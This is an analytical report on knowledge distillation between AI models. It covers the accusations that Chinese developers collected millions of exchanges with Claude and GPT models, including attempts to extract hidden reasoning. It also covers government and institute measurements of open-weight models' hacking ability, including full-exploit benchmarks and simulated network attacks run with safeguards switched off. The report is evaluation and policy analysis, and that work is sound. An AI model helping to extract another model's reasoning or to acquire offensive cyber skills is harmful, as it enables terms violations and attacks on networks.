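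R is the reward for completing the task, and E[R] is its average. π gives the model's probabilities for what it writes and does. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the hint changes those probabilities, and β sets the weight of that change. This objective therefore trains the model to find successful approaches that it could plausibly have found without the hint. A second objective trains it to repeat those successes when it has no hint. The model develops its own reasoning that leads to actions similar to the teacher's, but it never recovers the teacher's hidden reasoning.

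Penaloza and colleagues report that this method consistently beat the usual combination of SFT and RL, even when that combination used the teacher's full reasoning. This held for three student models, including one with 8 billion parameters. The students also improved on tool-using tasks outside their training.

Hiding the reasoning trace is therefore weaker protection than it seems, at least for tasks where the teacher's actions are visible and software can check whether they worked.

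A weaker model can benefit from a stronger one even without training. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write short notes on its methods, each with a label saying when to use it. A weaker model reads the labels, selects notes, and then answers with those notes in its context. The weaker model's parameters don't change, so this isn't distillation in the sense used here, and it adds nothing to any count of training compute.

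The notes raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 58.7% to 70.7% on spatial puzzles and from 49.8% to 67.5% on matching columns between data tables. They made no real difference on word puzzles or competition maths, even though Haiku trailed Opus most on maths. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B improved from 73.0% to 80.0% overall, with almost all of the gain coming from the table task.

Ozdayi and Wadhwa concluded that a note helps only if it applies to many problems and supplies a step the weaker model was leaving out. Each maths note was useful for few other problems, and Haiku chose none of them in 75% of its attempts. The evidence comes from only 119 short test problems in one benchmark, but it suggests that written advice can fix a bad habit more easily than supply a missing skill.

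### What separates large gains from small ones

The R1 student improved in maths but not in everything else. The table compares the student with Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the same model, using Ettinger and colleagues' scores for both.

| Test | Alibaba's version | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
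| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The chat score was probably poor because of the choice of training examples, since Olmo 3, whose examples included ordinary conversations, scored 69.1 after imitation. A developer can broaden a student model's abilities by collecting a wider range of answers, though this costs more.

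Factual knowledge looks harder to transfer. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly trains it to use that knowledge. Distillation on a larger scale may transfer more. The small Olmo 3 model trails Alibaba's Qwen 3 models on knowledge tests, and Ettinger and colleagues think this is mainly because Alibaba distilled those models from its largest one.

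The strength of the base model matters too. A 7-billion-parameter student from an earlier stage of the OpenThoughts work scored 14.3% on the 2024 AIME after training on 17,000 examples. The model that Guha and colleagues later started from scored 15.0% with no such training. Hu and colleagues' student, which was more than four times as large, reached 61.2% with only 920 examples, although those came from past AIME exams. The smaller models caught up when trained on more and better data, reaching 29.3% with 114,000 examples and 69.0% with 1.2 million.

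Some of these results are inflated because the tests resemble the training data. Hu and colleagues trained their student on 41 years of AIME problems, then tested it on the next two exams. Its gain on GPQA suggests that its habit of checking its work carried over to science, but such transfer has limits. Guha and colleagues' student improved greatly in maths and programming, but its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects.

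Most of these studies used Qwen students, and Alibaba has not released those models' pre-training data. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if a model's pre-training data includes test questions, even training with meaningless rewards can seem to work. The same could happen with distillation, since a few examples might prompt a model to use answers it had already memorised.

### From test scores to compute savings

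Epoch AI used several of these results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. It wanted to know whether companies with a tenth of frontier developers' compute could keep up with them. By its figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

One can convert a distilled student's test gain into a compute saving by estimating how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match the student's score. The estimate depends both on the student's gain and on how quickly ordinary models improve on that test as compute increases. If ordinary models gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a student that gains 10 points from distillation has saved a factor of 10. If they gain only 5 points per tenfold increase, the same student has saved a factor of 100.

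For the R1 students, the estimated compute saving was several-fold on GPQA but "multiple orders of magnitude" on MATH, or at least a hundredfold. Epoch AI found this difference suspicious and didn't explain it. One possible reason is that careful working, which a student can learn from examples, helps a lot in competition maths, while GPQA also requires scientific knowledge that a small model may never have acquired. Consistent with this, the 7-billion-parameter student reached 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. Scores on MATH are also close to the maximum, where ordinary training needs much more compute to gain a few points, so a small improvement counts as an enormous saving.

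Because these tests are narrow, Epoch AI also looked for models that had kept about 95% of a stronger model's performance across many tasks. It found two rough examples. One was Olmo 3, which came close to Qwen 3 after training on about a sixth as many tokens. For models of the same size, that means about a sixth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, because Olmo 3's developers also made other improvements. Epoch AI also says that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only that it is the best model whose training data is also public and that it narrows the gap to Qwen 3.

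The other example is OpenAI's mini models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. This is weaker evidence of what an outsider could achieve, because OpenAI had full access to the teacher, its small models do noticeably worse on some other tests, and people's preferences can fail to reflect large differences in ability, as the ChatGPT imitations showed.

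From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" but doesn't close it. If the saving were fourfold, for example, a company with a tenth of the compute could train as though it had 40%. Epoch AI gives several reasons for thinking that distillation won't close the gap:

- Small students lose capability, and it would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.
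- Distilled models may look better on popular tests than they are in general use.
- Leading companies can keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers.
- A developer still has to run its own large-scale RL.

Epoch AI calls the evidence for this estimate "patchy" and "shoddy", and describes its conclusion as a weak guess. The several-fold figure is consistent with the experiments, but nobody has measured it directly. It also covers only part of a developer's costs, because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and a saving on pre-training doesn't remove that expense.

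Epoch AI's most important caveat for safety may be that the savings can be much larger for narrow capabilities. Someone who wants help with one kind of attack doesn't need a model that is good at nearly everything, as a company competing with Claude would.

### Why a commercial training run is different

None of these experiments trained two otherwise identical large models, one with a competitor's outputs and one without, so they cannot show how much a commercial developer gains from distilling a rival's model.

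The experiments could overstate this gain because their starting points were so weak. A company without access to Claude or GPT would try to improve its model's reasoning in other ways, such as running more RL, paying experts to write solutions or learning from open-weight models. The value of distilling the closed model is only the improvement over those alternatives.

These experiments could also understate how much a student model can gain. A large developer has a stronger base model and can collect more varied prompts. It can also use the teacher to clean data and grade attempts, neither of which the ChatGPT imitation study did. And it can follow imitation with far more reinforcement learning than a university group can afford.

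Guha and colleagues found that more data kept helping, but they left open whether the gains level off as a student approaches its teacher. Most of the teachers were open-weight models from 2024 or 2025, so the results provide little evidence about how much a student would gain from a closed model that is well ahead of every open one. Most of the tests were short problems whose answers software can check. The shop and travel tasks come closest to independent work, but they are much simpler than the long projects in software and AI research that concern safety testers.

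## How much have real developers taken from other developers' models?

Since early 2025, American AI companies and government agencies have accused at least eight Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Some of the accusers have published query counts, which give a rough idea of how much material the developers collected but are a poor measure of how much the developers' models improved.

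### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models. OpenAI's investigation included DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In a memo to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News.

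Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. It attributed the traffic to them with "high confidence" based on technical records of the requests. Some of these records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

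In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank's summary of the accusations. Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September and covered seven developers. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each company.

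| Developer | February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | | | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
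| SenseTime | | | no count |

In their advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six firms' strategy and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They listed the American models that the firms had used and many of the skills the firms wanted. According to the agencies, Moonshot, for example, used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, one of the most advanced Chinese models.

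On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, begun in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. At the peak, on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026). OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to the same operation. It also said the requests had not necessarily succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

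The most recent claim has the least public evidence behind it. In October, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest releases. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the sources were anonymous and that no public technical records support the claim.

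### The denials and the counter-claim

The companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's February memo. None of the six firms in the September advisory immediately responded to Bloomberg (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

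On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the U.S. agencies' accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It added that American companies' own reports reveal that they "extensively distill Chinese models", according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Beijing had made a similar accusation in July, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance.

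Chinese officials took a softer line in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, their counterparts defended it as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right that the practice is common. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. But in defending distillation generally, the ministry doesn't address the accusation that these firms took outputs from companies that had forbidden it, or dispute any of the numbers.

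Some evidence also comes from sources other than the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies have developed software to automate distillation and employ specialists to prepare the training material. Some Chinese models also introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on text in which Claude names itself, although a model could also learn this from conversations that people have posted online. This evidence makes it hard to doubt that Chinese developers learn from American models, but it can't confirm a figure such as 151 million.

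### What the counts measure

An exchange is one request and one reply. The number of exchanges is larger than the number of training examples, possibly much larger, because the developer may never train on a given reply. Replies also vary from a long solution to a hard problem to a one-word grade. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean data Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers' requests with Claude, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges.

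The counts also cover different lengths of time, and some overlap. The count of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba runs into early June and the count of 151 million starts in May, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the February counts amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. MiniMax and Moonshot collected nearly all of them. The total is about 8 to 20 times the size of the 20-billion-token dataset used to fine-tune Olmo 3, and Lambert thought it was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. He expected these to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing.

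CNAS used the same estimate to argue that distillation matters a great deal. It compared the total with the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, and concluded that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 50 to 130 billion tokens. That is 8 to 20 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The three companies also took unequal shares, and by Lambert's method, DeepSeek's was smaller than R1's fine-tuning set.

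All these estimates depend on the number of tokens per exchange, which nobody outside the companies knows. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. That seems too high for a fine-tuning dataset. The average reply could be much shorter, because a coding agent works in many small steps and each may count as an exchange. The agencies write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". If meant literally, that would suggest about a thousand tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba would have collected about 151 billion tokens and the three companies in the February report about 16 billion.

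Even so, the later counts weaken part of Lambert's case, because if they are roughly right, DeepSeek's use of Claude was no longer a small experiment. Anthropic attributed 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek for two weeks of July as in its whole February report. Even at a thousand tokens each, those exchanges would come to 12 billion tokens, about twice the size of R1's fine-tuning set.

Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and independent work, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. That would be the most useful evidence in the dispute, but Anthropic's report gives no scores, model sizes or description of the experiments.

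### Dates that don't fit

The agencies' advisory goes further than the counts by matching particular teachers to particular students. Two of these matches have awkward dates.

The first concerns DeepSeek. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and its base model, V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve models came out later. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released in August and September 2025, which is also after the period the agencies give.

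The list makes more sense if "R1 and V3" includes the updates that DeepSeek released under the same names. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year, ending with V3.2 in December. It could have used GPT-5 to help train V3.2. Alternatively, the agencies may have listed everything they knew DeepSeek had collected under the company's two best-known models.

Under either reading, the list explains little about the original R1, the model that first caused alarm. Of the twelve teachers, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller version were available in time, and none of those was a reasoning model. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking hidden reasoning traces, but o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, isn't on the list. In testimony to the House committee, Mahmood (2026) called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek's paper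 describes using external data. But that data could have come from many places, and R1 learned to reason mostly through RL. R1 may well have learned something from OpenAI's models, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much.

The second match is between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, in June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Lambert concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3 as a teacher. Fine-tuning on a few billion tokens takes little computing time, so Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 data near the end of training. Collecting the data, testing it, and then building a long reinforcement learning stage on top of it would have been much harder.

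Anthropic's September report gives the agencies little support on this point. It describes the campaigns as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models, except for one against Fable, which Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish. The agencies and Lambert could also both be right, because Moonshot could have collected a lot of Fable 5 data but gained little from it before the release.

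OpenAI's accusation is similarly weak evidence of how Moonshot built Kimi K3. Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used the extracted reasoning to develop the model, but the requests peaked eight days after its release, so whatever Moonshot collected then could only have helped a later model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property to build Kimi K3, researchers objected to the lack of evidence and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

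These problems make the advisory weak evidence of which teacher model improved which student model, and by how much, but they cast little doubt on the claim that the queries took place.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. Anthropic makes a somewhat weaker claim, that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

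CNAS makes the fullest argument for this side. It reasons that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely, so they would be unlikely to put this much effort into a method that didn't work. It also cites Chinese researchers, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that the country's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". And China has no large industry of firms that pay experts to write training data, as Scale AI and others do in the United States. If Chinese developers aren't buying such data at home, they may be getting it from American models.

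The effort shows that distillation is worth its price, but a company would gladly pay that price for a modest improvement. At $20 per million tokens, Lambert's figure of 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $3 million to $8 million, while CNAS puts frontier training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that people had oversold distillation's effect. Zyphra distills other companies' models too, which gives him practical knowledge of the subject but also a reason to defend the practice. He says a teacher model's answers mostly give a student model a start, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning (RL). Without a teacher, a developer could have the model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune it on the best attempts. This would take more compute, but DeepSeek had already shown that a model could learn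 to reason through RL alone.

He also argued that Chinese companies could train their models on the work of human experts instead of the outputs of American models. American developers pay experts in maths, medicine and finance to write out their reasoning, and China has plenty of experts too. Chinese companies use American models because doing so is cheaper and easier.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited Chinese developers and found the same gap in the data industry that CNAS did. One team told his group that it had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor. But he thinks the problem is fairly easy to solve, because the data supply business has low barriers to entry. He expects that losing access to American models would set some companies back only temporarily.

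CNAS and Millidge therefore agree on much of what is happening, but they disagree about what Chinese developers would do without American models and how long it would take. A company that could build a good substitute in six months depends on American models for those six months. That may matter a lot commercially, but the company's long-term progress doesn't depend on distillation.

Millidge's argument about RL is weaker. He says the real bottlenecks are finding varied practice tasks, preventing the model from cheating on them, and grading the results accurately, and that developers have to solve these problems themselves. But Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its practice environments, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, provide solutions and judge answers. If so, Claude helped with some of the work he considers hardest. A developer could use a different coding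 model for part of this, including an open-weight one, so these reports don't show that Claude was essential.

Lambert thinks a developer can make large gains by using the leading model to enter an area where its own training is weak. His example is research-level physics, where American companies are far ahead. But he doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the general post-training ability of Chinese models.

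The history of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much developers have taken from each other's models either. On SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

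The gap narrowed mostly before the campaigns that the accusers have documented, then widened during a year when, according to the agencies, several Chinese firms were distilling heavily. This is evidence against the idea that distillation drives all of China's progress. But the gap might have widened further without distillation, and developers may have distilled earlier models without anyone noticing. SCSP itself warns that convergence doesn't establish causation.

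According to CNAS, outsiders can't measure the gain from distillation by training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. They don't have the base model, its training data or the distilled data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They can't infer the gain from test scores either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in maths and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could be because they distilled the skills that are easiest to copy, or because Chinese companies spent their limited compute on the skills that customers pay for.

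A sudden loss of access could roughly show how much developers depend on distilling other developers' models. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says early evidence suggests new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect from it by 90% to 99%. But the same report suggests Chinese developers turned to OpenAI in response, so they may not have gone long without a strong model to distill.

The evidence supports the claim that these companies have used American models on a large scale, and they probably benefited, though outsiders can't yet tell how much. It doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development. For safety testing, the share of overall progress that came from distillation matters less than Lambert's point about entering new areas, because a developer could owe little of its general progress to distillation and still use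 it to acquire a particular dangerous skill.

### The lawful route through open-weight models

A small developer can distill an open-weight model, or use it as the starting point for its own model, without querying a closed model.

Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin supervised fine-tuning, according to *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia doesn't estimate how much of Inkling's ability came from Kimi. It says Thinking Machines could legally learn from the Chinese model, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way.

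Inkling lends some support to Beijing's claim that American companies distill Chinese models. It also shows how a developer could gain capabilities from a company it has never had an account with. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 partly on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originated at Anthropic. According to Sequoia, the current pattern is that Chinese developers allegedly extract capabilities from closed American models and release open-weight models, which Western companies then lawfully train on. Nobody has measured how much of the original capability a model like Inkling retains after both steps. But Olmo 3 suggests that a developer using open models as teachers can build a model nearly as good as the best open models of its size.

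Distilling from open models also has practical advantages. A developer can use an open model's full reasoning and sometimes its output probabilities. It can also run the model on its own computers, where no provider sees the queries. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distill from because developers can modify and experiment with them. Since the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, a small developer that can't use Claude or GPT may lose less than those models' benchmark lead suggests.

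The second route, starting from an open model, is even simpler. A developer who downloads one gets all of its abilities immediately and can then fine-tune it for a particular purpose. This is now very common. Sequoia cites the ATOM Report, which found that the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Most of these adaptations probably have modest aims, such as improving a customer-service assistant, but someone who wants a model for cyberattacks can use the same method.

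The lawful option is narrower for closed American models. CNAS notes that OpenAI and some other developers sell tools that let business customers train custom versions of their models. The provider sets the terms, and OpenAI's terms generally prohibit building competing models.

The open-model route depends on companies continuing to publish their best models. According to Sequoia Capital, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models but had announced no final policy. Such a restriction would slow the supply of new models to distill from or build on, but developers could still use the ones they had already downloaded.

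### Which of these developers are small?

The accused companies vary greatly in size. Xu divides Chinese AI developers into independent companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and teams inside much larger technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen team and Xiaomi's MiMo team. He argues that the independent companies distill because they are short of data, while a team inside a large company can draw on its other businesses. When he made this argument, Anthropic had named only independent companies, in its February report. It has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi too, which complicates his explanation. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign is the largest it has measured.

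The independent companies are small compared with the frontier developers when measured by compute, as Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu showed. DeepSeek put the training cost of V3 at $5.6 million, slightly less than the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run at the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. If they are right, DeepSeek's true costs were higher, but its training compute was no higher, because American companies' computers generated that data.

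By most other standards, none of these companies is small. CNAS calls the firms that Anthropic named in February technically proficient and well capitalised, and they pre-train their own large models. A university group or a ten-person start-up couldn't match them, even with the same 13 million answers. The accusations are therefore better evidence about companies some way behind the frontier than about small developers in the ordinary sense.

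Small developers do distill closed models. The documents that Reuters reviewed describe universities and ordinary Chinese companies using OpenAI's models to prepare training data for Qwen and other systems. These developers are missing from the providers' accusations partly because they collect so little. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team, for example, selected only about 5,000 answers from o1. Providers find campaigns by looking for enormous, repetitive traffic, and a few thousand questions from one research group wouldn't stand out. Providers have also shown little interest in pursuing such cases. American academics and open-model developers used to worry about breaking the terms of use, according to Interconnects, but as of February 2026 no provider had taken action against any of the smaller ones.

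## Do the dangerous capabilities that safety tests look for carry over?

Outsiders can download and test open-weight models, so these models provide most of the public evidence about what developers behind the frontier have achieved. Testers often report the results as a lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and another group's model reaching it. The lag in general ability is a useful baseline, because dangerous skills should show a longer lag if they are harder to copy than other skills.

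### The lag in general ability

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated the average lag since January 2026 using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

A model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the lag of any single model is very approximate. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

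The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, arrived at a lag twice as long. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. It used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the model solves the task with probability

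p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the models' successes and failures. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 solves it half the time. Overall, V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

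The two estimates differ partly because Edwards and Emberson averaged over the leading open models, while CAISI looked at one. They also used different tests, and the choice of tests can change the estimate a great deal. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with models only two months older. The table gives some of CAISI's results.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
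|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Much of the eight-month lag comes from the last three rows, and two of those tests are private, so outsiders can't inspect the questions or check whether they favour some models. This matters more because CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test it ran on V4, so that one test may account for about a fifth of the result.

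Private tests are also useful because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also ran V4 on its own rented chips and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score, to check that a faulty setup wasn't making the model look weak. V4 also did badly on the hacking test, which is public, although CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks. So the private tests probably don't account for the whole lag, though they may exaggerate it.

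A single ability score can also hide large differences between subjects. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in maths but solved less than half as many hacking problems. Evaluators therefore have to test for dangerous capabilities directly.

### Tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has separately measured the lag in hacking. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. A person with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

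The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

On the separate tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

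DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this range less neatly. It matched a model five months older on the separate tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even at its release. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore at least seven months and probably longer. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan.

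CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the hacking lag at about four months. It found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together. They used the same simulated network and also ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each milestone it reaches, starting with steps such as making the program crash. The last milestone,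 which counts as a full exploit, is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target.

The institutes switched off the American developers' outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The table shows the results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the leading models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's lack of full exploits. The other figures come from the institutes' text.

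| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Real networks are harder to attack in some ways, because the simulated one has no active defenders, doesn't penalize setting off alarms and was built with a path to the end.

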